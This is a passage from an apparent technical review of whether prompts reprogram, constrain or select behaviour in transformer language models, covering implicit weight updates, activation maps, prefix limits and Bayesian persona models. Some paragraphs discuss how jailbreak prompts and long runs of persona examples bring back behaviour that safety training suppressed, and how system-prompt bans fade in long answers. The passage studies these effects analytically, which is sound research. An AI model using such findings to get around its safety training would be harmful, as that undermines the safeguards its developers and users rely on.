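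The original proof covered only the last position in the prompt, and its blocks differed slightly from those in common use. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended it to every position, every block and the usual placement of the rescaling steps, with a separate correction for each position. They checked the result on five-layer regression models.

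In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) extended the theorem to the architectures of Gemma, Llama, Falcon and other current models. Many of these have no bias at the end of the MLP, so the leftover δA has to go into another weight matrix or a scaling vector. The researchers asked Gemma 3 1B for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They then generated the forecast from a copy without the request in its prompt, recomputing the copy's corrected weights before every token. With 32-bit numbers, every token matched the original's. With 16-bit numbers, 87.5 percent matched, and all of them did after the researchers changed the method to reduce rounding errors. The method also worked on Falcon-7B, and on Gemma 3 4B with an image in the prompt.

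### What the equivalence leaves open

The theorem is correct and general, but it doesn't show that a prompt reprograms the model, because the same algebra works for any machine that multiplies an input by a stored number. A device that stores the number 5 turns an input of 2 into 10 and an input of 3 into 15. It would also turn 2 into 15 if it stored 7.5. Changing the input from 2 to 3 therefore gives the same output as changing the stored number from 5 to 7.5, but nobody would say that typing 3 had reprogrammed the device.

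Dherin and colleagues call the weight change implicit because the model never computes it. The corrected block is a different computation that gives the same output. Calculating the correction requires running the model with the prompt first, since the formula contains A(C, x). Goldwaser and colleagues likewise state that a context's equivalence to a weight change doesn't imply that the model carries out such a change.

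The correction also exists for every context. A page of random letters changes attention's output, so it has a ΔW, and so does any prompt given to a network with random weights. A prompt that bans the word "Paris" has a ΔW whether or not the model obeys. The existence of a weight change therefore can't show that a prompt has taught the model anything or altered an inclination.

One correction also does not work for a whole prompt. In the example above, suppose a second token has A(x₂) = (0, 1) and A(C, x₂) = (1, 1). The corrected matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) leaves (0, 1) unchanged, but the context should turn it into (1, 1). A matrix whose rows are both (1, 1) works for both tokens. Suppose a third token has an attention output of (1, 1) with or without the context. That matrix then gives (2, 2) instead of (1, 1), and no other matrix works for all three tokens, because the first two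 determine all four entries. The context therefore corresponds to a separate ΔW for each token, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights that applies to all of them.

Without the context, δA and ΔW are both zero, so the theorem gives no reason to think that the instruction changes how the model tends to respond to prompts that don't include it.

A result from Goldwaser and colleagues further weakens the link to the computation view. In principle, correcting only the final layer can reproduce the whole effect of a prompt. Rounding errors interfere with this version, but corrections spread over the last few layers reproduced the output well. In a model corrected this way, all the earlier layers run as if there were no prompt and the last few adjust the result, which is close to what the restraint view describes. Since the same prompted output can be reproduced by changing every layer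 or only the late ones, the equivalence doesn't establish which description fits the original model.

### The resemblance to gradient descent

In 2022 and 2023, von Oswald, Akyürek, Dai and their colleagues had argued that transformers, at least in simplified form, learn from the examples in a prompt by something like gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues give this idea a more general form. As the context grows by one token at a time, the equivalent weights pass through a sequence W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, and each step has the form of a gradient descent step:

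W_next = W − h·∇L(W)

Here h is the step size, 1/‖A(x)‖², and ∇L is the gradient of the loss L that the step is supposed to reduce.

The gradient form means little by itself, because a suitable loss exists for any sequence of matrices. If a step adds a matrix G, one can define L(W) as −1/h times the sum of the products of matching entries in G and W, where h is the step size. The gradient of that loss is −G/h, so a step of gradient descent adds exactly G. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the gradient form "an algebraic consequence of the additive structure of the weight updates". The loss also changes at every token. It needn't measure error on a task, and for an ordinary prompt there may be no task whose error it could measure.

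The loss is recognizable in one special case. When attention omits the softmax, the MLP is a single linear layer, and the weights are chosen by hand, processing the examples in the prompt is equivalent to one step of gradient descent on the squared prediction error. This proves that a network of this kind can learn from its prompt by gradient descent, but not that a trained language model does so when it reads "do not give legal advice".

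### Replacing a prompt with one fixed correction

The equivalence would be stronger evidence about tendencies if a single correction, computed once, could replace a prompt on new inputs, because the prompt would then amount to one lasting change in the model. Researchers have tried to replace prompts this way, with mixed results.

In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) ran a model on a set of examples with and without an instruction, then averaged the differences the instruction made at each layer. They added this average as a vector and fitted a single matrix that best approximates all the token-by-token corrections. On Gemma 3 1B, they compared the original model with the instruction in its prompt to the corrected model without the instruction.

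| Task | Original model with the prompt | Corrected model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up entries in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

An instruction to rewrite abusive comments politely also worked after the conversion. The share of toxic outputs was 6.2 percent with the correction and 6.7 percent with the prompt, although the corrected model's rewrites were further in meaning from the reference versions. Mazzawi and colleagues call the translation and capitals results highly comparable to prompting, which is fair for translation but hard to accept for capitals, where accuracy fell by 31 points. In the dictionary task, performance also dropped sharply when the question was worded differently from the one used to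 compute the correction.

Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, report much worse results on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Their six tasks included antonyms, past tenses and simple arithmetic. The model answered 89.3 percent of questions correctly with 16 examples in the prompt, and 0.3 percent with neither examples nor corrections. Writing a rank-1 correction based on Dherin and colleagues' formula into the weights once raised accuracy to only 12.8 percent. Most of the correct answers came from naming capitals, while accuracy on translation and arithmetic stayed at zero. They caution that a better implementation might score higher, since they tuned only the layer and the strength of the correction.

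The failure isn't because rank-1 matrices are too simple. When Skianis and Likas used ordinary training to find a rank-1 change from the same 16 examples, accuracy reached 88.2 percent, almost as high as with the prompt. But when they replaced the "Input" and "Output" labels in the test with a question-and-answer wording, accuracy fell to 48 percent with the trained change and stayed at 89 percent with the examples in the prompt. A prompt lets the model compute a new response to each wording, and a small fixed correction seems to lose much of that flexibility.

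A fixed correction can still be useful without replacing the whole context. *PatchKV* (2026) combines one such correction per context with a compressed store of the context's keys and values, so the correction only has to make up for what the compression loses.

### Measuring how a new question rearranges activations

The theorem takes attention's output as given, so it can't describe how a prompt changes the processing of content. Cheng and Kriegeskorte studied that directly in the experiment described earlier, which keeps the content the same and changes only the question about it. They used three text models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three that also take images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). They tested these on three text datasets and three image datasets, each with 1,000 to 1,920 items. One text dataset contained short stories that combined eight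 emotions with eight topics.

For each story, the model's activation at the last input token is one point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The 1,920 stories form one cloud of points when the prompt asks about the topic and another when it asks about the emotion. Cheng and Kriegeskorte looked for a single rule that maps each story's point in the first cloud to its point in the second. They tried five kinds of rule, each a more general version of the one before.

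| Map | Formula | What it can do to the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | x + b | Move every point by the same amount |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | Turn or reflect the cloud and change its overall size |
| Rotation with scaling per axis | b + (x − a)QD | Stretch the turned cloud by a different factor along each coordinate axis |
| Affine map | b + (x − a)M | Stretch and mix directions in any combination |
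| Nonlinear map | b + g(x − a) | Bend the cloud, using a small neural network g |

They fitted each map on four-fifths of the items and tested it on the rest, rotating through the data five times. The score compares the remaining error with the distance between the clouds before any correction:

R² = 1 − (squared error after the map) / (squared distance before the map)

A shift accounted for the largest share of the change in every group of prompt pairs, and dominated in the early layers. The additional freedom of an affine map accounted for the next largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Scaling along each axis and bending the cloud of activations added least. When the question changes, most of the movement in an activation is therefore the same for every story.

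Cheng and Kriegeskorte also examined which items the model places close together. When the question is how many people are in a photograph, for instance, a picture of two people should lie nearer to a picture of three than to a picture of ten. They compared the distances between all pairs of points with the distances expected for a given attribute. In the upper layers, the match was clearly better when the prompt was about that attribute than when it was about something else.

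### Why a shift can change the answer

To test whether the model uses what the maps capture, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran it with one question (A) and, at a single layer, replaced the last input token's activation with the mapped one. They then checked whether the answer addressed the other question (B) and whether it was correct. For comparison, they also inserted the real activation from a run with question B.

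Adding the same shift b to every point leaves the distances between them unchanged, because (x₁ + b) − (x₂ + b) = x₁ − x₂. A shift therefore can't improve the arrangement of the points, but the shift alone made the answers considerably more like those to question B.

The best shift, b, is the average activation under question B minus the average under question A. Averaging removes most of what is specific to each story or image and keeps what the question contributes every time, such as the kind of answer it calls for. In LLaVA-OneVision, question A asked whether there were people in a photograph and question B asked how many. Applying the shift at layer 22 changed "yes" to "two", "four" or "five", usually matching the answer the model gave with the real activation from question B. For two photographs without people, though, the model kept answering "no", whereas the real activation produced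 "0" and "zero".

When question A was the irrelevant "What is the capital of France?", the shift changed the answer from "Paris" to "two", whether the photograph showed nobody, two people or five. The shift made the model answer with a number, but that number did not depend on the image. With the affine map, the answers varied with the image, and in five of the seven published examples they matched the answer obtained with the real activation.

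The map is the same for every image, so it can't contain the number of people in a particular one. Either the activation already held information about the people while the model was preparing to say "Paris", or the altered activation caused later layers to retrieve that information from the image. In both cases, the model had processed the photograph in a way that could be used to answer a different question. This evidence suggests that a prompt works partly by changing which of the available information reaches the answer.

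The shift didn't work equally well everywhere. After a shift or a rotation at layer 27, Qwen3-VL typically still answered "yes, there are people in this image", but after an affine map it usually gave a count.

### Why an affine map comes close to the task's arrangement

An affine map can enlarge some differences between items and shrink others. As an invented example, suppose a story has two coordinates, one for topic and one for emotion. When the question is about topic, a happy story about work is at (10, 1), a sad story about work is at (10, −1), and a happy story about travel is at (−10, 1). The two work stories are 2 units apart and the two happy stories are 20 apart, so the stories cluster by topic.

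Dividing the topic coordinate by 10 and multiplying the emotion coordinate by 10 moves the three stories to (1, 10), (1, −10) and (−1, 10). The work stories are now 20 units apart and the happy stories 2, so the stories cluster by emotion. A shift or a rotation could not do this because both preserve distances, and uniform scaling could not because it preserves the ratios between distances.

In this example, scaling each axis separately is enough. In a real model, topic and emotion are spread over many coordinates that also carry other information, so separating them requires combining coordinates. This would explain why scaling each axis improved the arrangement somewhat, but the affine map was the first to bring it close to the arrangement for question B. The nonlinear map brought it closer still, but the added improvement was smaller.

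A filter that acted only on finished words would not bring happy stories together inside the model, so the result favors the computation view over a crude version of the restraint view. However, Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured at the last input token, the position from which the model writes its answer, and this weakens the evidence. In the upper layers, activations that are about to produce "joy" should resemble one another whatever happened earlier. Part of the rearrangement may therefore reflect the answer the model is about to write.

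The size of the affine map is another reason for caution. An activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so the matrix M has nearly 17 million entries, which Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted on about 1,500 stories. They penalized large entries and tested the maps on held-out stories, which guards against simple memorization. But those stories came from the same generated collection, and the maps transferred only partly to a different one. Among the text datasets, performance fell most when they applied maps fitted on the emotional stories to passages in various writing styles. Rewording the question mattered less. In Llama-3-8B, maps fitted on a paraphrase explained the change produced by the original question about as well as maps fitted on that question, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, this was true mainly of the deeper layers.

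### What a test at one layer and one token leaves out

Like Rana's patching, the test replaces one activation at one position and leaves the rest of the prompt, here question A, available to later layers. Even inserting the real activation from question B doesn't recreate a full run with question B. A map could therefore capture the change at its own position well and still fail the test because the rest of the prompt outweighs that change.

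A successful swap is also ambiguous. Near the top of the model, as in Rana's patching at layer 27, it shows that the activation holds the answer, but not how the model arrived at it. The maps summarize the difference between two finished runs at one depth, without identifying the attention heads or MLPs that produced it. The model itself need not rotate or stretch anything. Fitting a map also requires activations from runs with question B.

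The test also ends after one reply of at most 50 tokens, so it can't establish whether a prompt's effect lasts through a long exchange, during which the model's representations may change. The shift is the same operation as activation steering, which raises the question of whether steering can imitate prompts in general. Answering that requires a direct comparison of the two methods.

The most important gap for the dispute over constraints is that Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared only prompts that asked different questions, none of which forbade anything. Asking a model about emotion instead of topic requires it to find a new answer, whereas telling it not to say "Paris" rules out one answer to the same question. The model may handle the ban by rearranging its activations as it does when the question changes, or it may find the usual answer and suppress it late, as Rana's measurements suggest.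 Fitting these maps between runs with and without a ban, both at the positions where the model recalls the answer and at the one where it writes it, would help distinguish these possibilities.

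## The view that a prompt selects among abilities and tendencies learned in training

A prompt changes what a model computes but not the weights it learned in training. On the selection view, a prompt can therefore bring out a learned behavior, favor one over another, or combine several, but it can't create a new one. Support for this view comes partly from a proof about attention and partly from a statistical model that treats a prompt as evidence.

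### What a prefix does to one attention layer

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) analyzes prefixes, the learned vectors that a trainer places before the text at every layer. A prefix can do anything a written prompt can, because the trainer could set its vectors to the activations that the written prompt would have produced. Any limit on prefixes therefore also applies to written prompts that come before the content.

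In the attention formula given earlier, write e(i, j) for exp(q_i · k_j / √d), so that the weight a(i, j) is e(i, j) divided by its sum over the content positions. A prefix of one vector, at position 0, adds a term to that sum and leaves the numerator alone:

a′(i, j) = e(i, j) / [e(i, 0) + sum over content positions m of e(i, m)]

If the prefix takes a share w of the attention, the content positions divide the rest in the same proportions as before. The layer's output at position i, which was t, moves toward the prefix's value vector v₀:

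a′(i, j) = (1 − w) · a(i, j)

t′ = w · v₀ + (1 − w) · t

The vector v₀ does not depend on the content, which affects only w, the amount of attention that goes to the prefix. This also gives a formula for δA, which the implicit weight update took as given: δA = t′ − t = w · (v₀ − t).

Suppose a position gives two content words attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and an added prefix then takes half of the attention. The words' weights become 0.3 and 0.2, still in the ratio 3 to 2. If the two words have the values (10, 0) and (0, 10), the output without the prefix is (6, 4). A prefix with the value (−4, 14) changes the output to 0.5 · (−4, 14) + 0.5 · (6, 4) = (1, 9).

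Fine-tuning could produce the same output by changing the attention weights to 0.1 and 0.9, but the two methods give different outputs for other content. If the two words swap values but keep their keys, the fine-tuned layer gives (9, 1), because it still attends mostly to the second word. The layer with the prefix gives 0.5 · (−4, 14) + 0.5 · (4, 6) = (0, 10), because the prefix pushes the output in a fixed direction without changing the relative attention between the two words.

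A longer prefix has several value vectors, so in principle its effect can vary with the input. But Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes received attention spread over their positions in almost the same way for every input. They also confirmed on the first layer of Meta's language model LLaMA that a prefix does not change how attention is divided proportionally among the content words.

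### Sorting experiments

To find out what this means for learning, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on simple tasks with lists of numbers, then froze the weights and trained a prefix for a target task.

| Tasks learned in training | Target task | Accuracy with a prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort ascending | Sort descending | 0% |
| Sort ascending, sort descending, add 1, add 2 | Any one of the four | 90 to 98% |
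| The same four | Sort ascending and add 1 | 93% |
| The same four | Replace each number with its count in the list | 1% |

The first model, which had one layer with one attention head, sorted lists of ten digits in ascending order with 91 percent accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy, but a prefix never produced a correct list. The model had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first. Descending order requires it to attend to the largest first, and a prefix can't change how much attention the model gives to one number relative to another.

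The second row is the closest to selection in the ordinary sense. This model was trained on the four tasks in equal proportion, with nothing to indicate which one applied, so without a prefix it picked among them at random. A trained prefix made it perform the target task almost every time and the other three almost never. Petrov and colleagues compared the attention layer's output at the last input position with and without the prefix. The activations formed a separate cluster for each task with the prefix, but did not indicate the coming task without it. The model seems to compute all four answers in parallel, and the prefix's effect on the attention output determines which one the MLP passes on.

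A 40-layer model that had learned the same four tasks could combine two of them when given a prefix, although its accuracy on the combination was zero without one. Even with a prefix, it failed to count how often each number appears in a list, which would turn 3, 5, 3 into 2, 1, 2. Counting isn't difficult for a transformer, since two layers with two heads each can do it exactly.

Petrov and colleagues compared a prefix with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that adds a small trainable correction to existing weight matrices, in a four-layer model. With equal numbers of trainable values, LoRA reached 92 percent on the counting task and the prefix 0 percent, so the prefix's small size doesn't explain its failure.

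This comparison also weakens their explanation. They applied LoRA only to the MLPs, so the matrices that produce queries and keys stayed frozen, as they do with a prefix. A model can therefore learn to count without changing those matrices. The prefix must be limited by how little its influence can vary with the content, not by the frozen attention matrices alone. A failed training run also doesn't prove that no suitable prefix exists, at least in the deeper models, which the one-layer proof doesn't cover.

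Petrov and colleagues conclude from these results that if prompts can't create new behavior, a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to give harmful answers shows that the training only masked a skill it was supposed to remove. Their third experiment is a reason for caution, because a prefix made the model sort a list and add 1, which it had never done before, and this required only that it have the two skills separately. A harmful answer could likewise combine harmless skills, so a successful attack shows that the model had the component skills, but not necessarily a tendency to combine them.

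Current models have already learned to answer questions while avoiding a given word, so the experiments give no real reason to doubt that a prompt can impose a ban such as "do not say Paris". Whether the ban works depends on how strongly the prompt favors avoiding the word over the model's usual behavior, which the prefix theorem does not measure.

### Attention in later layers

The proof covers one layer whose input is fixed. In a deep model, a prefix changes the first layer's output, which is the second layer's input, so the prefix can change what the second layer attends to. Petrov and colleagues show this themselves, leaving out the MLPs and residual additions for simplicity.

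Suppose the prefix takes half of the attention at every position in the first layer. Each position's output is then (v₀ + t_i)/2. Writing H for the product of the second layer's query and key matrices, and leaving out the usual scaling, the score between positions i and j becomes

¼ · (v₀·H·v₀ + t_i·H·v₀ + v₀·H·t_j + t_i·H·t_j)

The first two terms are the same for every j, so they don't affect the proportions. The last term is a quarter of the original score. The third term depends on j and can raise one content word's score above another's. If the original scores of two words were 2 and 0, the first received e², or 7.4, times as much attention as the second. If the third term's product is 0 for the first word and 8 for the second, the new scores are 0.5 and 2, and the second word now receives e^1.5, or 4.5, times as much attention as the first.

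Petrov and colleagues still regard this as a limited change, because each new term involves only one content position. Fine-tuning can alter H itself, and so change how every pair of positions interacts.

In larger models the changes are substantial. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that a trained prefix visibly altered the attention pattern among the real words in the final layer of LLaMA2-7B-Chat. They also compared activations at layer 18 in tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with those in the original model, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical activations. The score was 0.998 with LoRA, and 0.880, 0.824 and 0.796 with prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 vectors.

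The attention maps come from only one example per dataset, and the similarity score measures activations rather than attention. Even so, the results make it hard to apply the one-layer limit directly to a deep language model. They don't contradict the theorem, which doesn't rule out changes in later layers.

They also do not show that prefixes teach new abilities. In the same study, models with prefixes performed worse than models with LoRA, even though the prefixes changed activations much more. Wang and colleagues attribute this to w, the share of attention that goes to the prefix. A long prefix takes so much attention that too little is left for the input, while a short prefix has little influence when the input is long.

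### Models that a prompt can make do anything

Some mathematical results seem to refute the selection view. The review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes a proof that a frozen transformer with suitable prefixes can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function. The transformer needs only one attention head per layer, but the number of layers must grow with sequence length. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) proves a similar result for an eight-layer transformer with a special activation function in its first layer.

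In these proofs, the mathematician designs the transformer so that prompts can control it. The theorems show that there is a transformer that can compute any function when given the right prompt, not that every transformer can. Petrov and colleagues include a construction of this kind in their own paper. Its prompt is a single vector that stores the desired answer to every possible input, and the network only looks up the right entry. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce a network like that.

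Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any reasonably smooth function, given the right soft prompt. This result is harder to dismiss than one that uses a network designed for the purpose. An untrained network has no learned abilities to select from, so the task comes entirely from the prompt.

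In their proof, the prompt makes attention imitate kernel regression, a standard statistical method that estimates a function at a new point by averaging its known values at nearby points. The vectors in the prompt hold the information about the function, and attention does the averaging. Building such a prompt requires already knowing the function well. The vectors may also have to be very large or very numerous, and they needn't correspond to any words.

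### Limits on prompts made of words

A written prompt can use only the embeddings of real tokens. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved several limits on such prompts, partly by counting. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens, there are 1,000 prompts of three tokens and 100,000 answers of five tokens. If the model always picks the most probable token, each prompt yields one answer to a given question, so the three-token prompts can produce at most 1,000 of the 100,000 answers.

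Longer prompts don't remove every limit. Yu and colleagues show that for some sets of questions, no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers if the prompt's length grows at most as a power of the answers' length. As a prompt gets longer, it takes up more of the model's attention, and the outputs for two similar questions become more alike. If the prompt is far longer than the answer, the model gives almost the same answer to any two questions of equal length that end in the same token. Yu and colleagues also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

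Another of their theorems shows that if the prompt is short and the answer very long, the prompt's average effect per token shrinks toward zero, even if it strongly affects the beginning of the answer. A system prompt that bans a topic might therefore have less effect late in a long answer.

Attention scores have a finite range, so enough new text must dilute any prompt, but the amount needed depends on the model and can be large. If one attention head scores a token of the ban 10 points above every other token, that token still gets half of the head's attention when the text contains about 22,000 (e^10) others. The theorem establishes that the prompt's effect fades in the limit, but it doesn't predict when a given model will stop following a rule.

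Yu and colleagues explain that their results don't conflict with the proofs that prompts can do anything, because those proofs use either soft prompts, which aren't restricted to real tokens, or transformers built for the task.

In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) chose target probabilities for the next token and searched for prompts that would make GPT-2, Falcon-7B and two Llama models reproduce them. Soft prompts came closer than prompts made of real tokens. The easiest targets put nearly all the probability on a few tokens or spread it almost evenly, and those in between were the hardest. Targets that a language model had generated were easier to reproduce than random ones, even when they came from a different model.

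The selection view would predict this last finding, since it suggests that prompts mostly reach the kinds of output that models already produce. But models with random weights also had difficulty with intermediate targets, so that difficulty must come from the architecture or the search method, not from training.

### A prompt as evidence

The limits on prefixes concern what a model can do. For tendencies, supporters of the selection view rely on Bayesian statistics. They suppose that training leaves a model with a set of concepts, such as tasks, topics or personas, and that each concept c comes with its own way of continuing a text. Given a prompt x, the probability of an output y is a weighted average over concepts:

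p(y | x) = sum over c of p(y | c) · p(c | x)

The weight p(c | x) is the model's belief, in a technical sense, that concept c applies. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to p(x | c) · p(c). The prior p(c) comes from training and stays fixed, while p(x | c) measures how well the prompt fits the concept. With two alternatives, the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the prompt = prior odds × likelihood ratio

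The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the prompt is under one concept than under the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's prior odds of acting as an assistant that refuses legal questions are 1 to 99, a probability of 1 percent. Suppose also that a system prompt forbidding legal advice is 1,000 times more probable if the model is about to act as such an assistant than if it isn't. The prompt then raises the odds to 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91 percent.

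A user then adds a long conversation in which the assistant answers one legal question after another. This text is 100 times more probable with an ordinary assistant, so the odds fall to 1,000 to 9,900, or about 9 percent, and the model mostly gives legal advice again. The instruction still multiplies the odds by 1,000, since without it the same conversation would have left them at 1 to 9,900, or 0.01 percent. In powers of ten, the prior contributes −2, the instruction +3 and the conversation −2, which leaves −1.

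Like the restraint view, this version of the selection view holds that the original tendency persists, here as the prior, and keeps influencing the result. But the tendency appears as a share of the final probabilities (9 percent after the instruction alone), so this view doesn't need a hidden impulse pushing against the instruction.

Rana's experiment with forbidden words offers a rough test. If a ban multiplies the odds of the forbidden word by the same factor on every question, one case is enough to calculate the factor. When the word's baseline probability is 0.9, its odds are 9 to 1. Rana's fitted curve gives a violation rate of 39 percent at that baseline, or odds of 0.64 to 1, so the ban multiplied the odds by about 0.07. At a baseline of 0.1, the same factor would give a violation rate of 0.8 percent, but the curve gives 6.5 percent.

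The simplest Bayesian rule therefore correctly predicts the direction of the ban's effect but not its size. The ban works less well than predicted on words that were already unlikely, perhaps because mentioning them also primes the model to produce them. A more flexible rule could give the ban a different likelihood ratio on each question, but would then predict much less.

### Belief dynamics

Bigelow and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the behavior of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 1,000 questions for each of five personas that the model rarely adopts unprompted, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each was a yes-or-no question about whether the model would make a given statement. The prompt contained up to 128 questions with answers that fit the persona, followed by the test question.

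Each of those answers is evidence for the persona, so the log of the odds should rise with their number, N. Bigelow and colleagues allow for diminishing returns by raising N to a power β below 1, and they add a term for activation steering with strength m:

log-odds of the persona = b + γ · N^β + a · m

The constant b is the log of the prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and a is the effect of steering. In this formula, examples supply evidence, whereas steering acts like a change in the prior.

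With the invented values b = −6, γ = 1.5 and β = 0.5, and without steering, the model would match the persona 0.2 percent of the time with no examples, 5 percent with 4, 50 percent with 16 and 99.8 percent with 64. The behavior seems to appear suddenly, though the evidence builds up smoothly. The odds are even when

N = ((−b − a · m) / γ)^(1/β)

which is 16 in this case. Steering that adds 3 to the log-odds lowers the number to 4.

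Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on steering strengths they had not used to fit it. Across the five personas, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. For the number of examples at which the persona takes over, the correlation was 0.97. Predicting that number is useful because attackers use long series of examples to bring back behavior that safety training suppressed.

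The close fit is weaker evidence for Bayesian reasoning than the correlations suggest. The formula has four adjustable numbers and the curves are smooth, so predicting behavior at a strength between others is fairly easy. Bigelow and colleagues had no independent measure of the prior, and estimated b from the same behavior it is supposed to explain. The power β also departs from the simplest Bayesian calculation, in which every independent example would count as much as the last.

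They fitted averages over many prompts and considered only two alternatives at a time. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, their steering had no clear effect. Most importantly for bans, the prompts in the main experiment contained examples of a behavior but no instructions to avoid one.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the same beliefs inside models. They trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of sources, such as dice with different biases. In the middle layers, each source had its own direction, or task vector. For sources seen in training, the model's activations were close to a weighted average of these vectors, with weights that followed the probabilities Bayes' rule assigns to the sources. Yan, Yang and Zhong found that the corresponding weights in an instruction-tuned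 language model also tracked the accumulating examples in Bigelow and colleagues' persona experiment.

A model could also handle a die it had never seen if training had included enough different dice. It then used how often each number appeared in the prompt, and it represented these frequencies in directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. The same network can therefore select a known task or work out a new one from the prompt. The ability to work out new tasks also comes from training, but it extends to tasks the model wasn't trained on.

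### Coins that a prompt can and cannot imitate

The Bayesian account also predicts that no prompt can achieve certain targets. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, tested this with coin flips, for which the best possible predictions are known exactly. They trained small networks on sequences of 100 flips, each from a coin whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

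After such training, the ideal prediction for the next flip is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). Showing the network many flips of a coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time can make it predict like an expert on that coin. With 400 heads in 2,000 flips, the ideal prediction is 401/2,002, or almost exactly 0.2. Six flips are too few, because the closest possible predictions are 1/8, after no heads, and 2/8, after one.

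In the experiment, even the best prompt of six real flips did not make the transformer's predictions optimal. A soft prompt of six learned vectors did so on sequences of 50 flips, the length used to tune it, and the predictions were only slightly worse at 200 flips. Learned vectors can therefore convey much more evidence than the same number of real tokens.

The other target was a mixture in which each sequence came from one of two coins, one with a 20 percent chance of heads and the other with an 80 percent chance, and the network had to infer which. No prompt produced optimal predictions, not even a soft prompt of 25 vectors, but full fine-tuning and LoRA did in the transformer.

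No series of flips can make both the 20 percent coin and the 80 percent coin likely and everything in between unlikely, because tails favor the first coin and count against the second. After h heads and t tails, the belief that the coin's probability of heads is p is proportional to p^h · (1 − p)^t, which has a single peak at h/(h + t). This limit depends on what the network learned in training, since a network trained only on the two coins would start with the right prior and need no prompt.

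These results match the theory closely, but the networks are tiny and their training data is simple. Genewein and colleagues also found that soft prompts made a transformer with random weights predict both the two-coin mixture and the full range of coins nearly optimally, although its predictions deteriorated quickly beyond 50 flips. As in Hsu and Lai's proof, the network had learned nothing that the prompt could select. The Bayesian account doesn't cover this result, because it is about prompts that resemble the training data, and learned vectors can work in other ways.

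### How closely language models follow Bayes' rule

The Bayesian account is applied more broadly than its theory supports. In 2022, Xie and colleagues showed that an ideal predictor performs Bayesian inference from its prompt if its training data comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, a simple type of random process. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof depends on specific assumptions and doesn't extend to arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

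Direct tests of language models have had mixed results. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models' beliefs are consistent with one another and whether they match the correct answer. It found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on new information in a prompt.

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) examines how much a model should rely on an instruction, and measures the instruction's value in examples. The task was to predict numbers from a hidden rule with five unknown quantities, and the instruction gave an estimate of each. An accurate instruction that is always relevant is worth about 106 examples to an ideal predictor. If one instruction in ten belongs to another task, the value drops to 4.7 examples, because the predictor can't tell whether the instruction it was given applies. After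 100 examples it can usually tell, and the instruction is worth 83.5 more examples.

Small transformers that Nguyen and colleagues trained on this task came close to the ideal, but they kept giving instructions the weight they had learned in training. Networks trained with one irrelevant instruction in ten gave instructions a weight of about 0.88 even in a test where every instruction was relevant, so they got only 60 percent of the possible benefit. How far a prompt can shift a model therefore depends partly on training. This may be why fine-tuning by Castricato and colleagues made bans more effective without changing how often the models raised the topic when it wasn't banned.

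All the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested made far too little use of very precise instructions when they answered directly, but most came close to the ideal predictor when they wrote out their reasoning first.

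## Whether a suppressed answer is still at work inside the model

When a model follows an instruction not to say "Paris", the answer could remain inside it in three senses. A probe may still detect "Paris" in the activations, those activations may still influence what the model writes, or the model may return to "Paris" as soon as the instruction weakens. Each claim needs its own test, but researchers sometimes treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

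| What survives | How to test it | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Readable information | Apply a probe to the activations, including under prompts it wasn't trained on | Whether any later layer uses the information |
| Information that affects the output | Delete or replace it and see whether the output changes | Whether it pushes toward the suppressed answer or helps the model carry out the instruction |
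| A behavior that would return | Keep the instruction in the prompt but reduce its influence | Whether the model had already computed the answer or computes it anew |

All three views predict that the old behavior will come back if the instruction is deleted altogether, because the weights haven't changed. Deleting it therefore can't show which view is right.

Much of the recent evidence comes from prompts that lead a model to give false answers. One advantage of studying these prompts rather than word bans is that the suppressed answer is always the true one, so a single probe for truth can cover thousands of questions.

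### False examples and the middle layers

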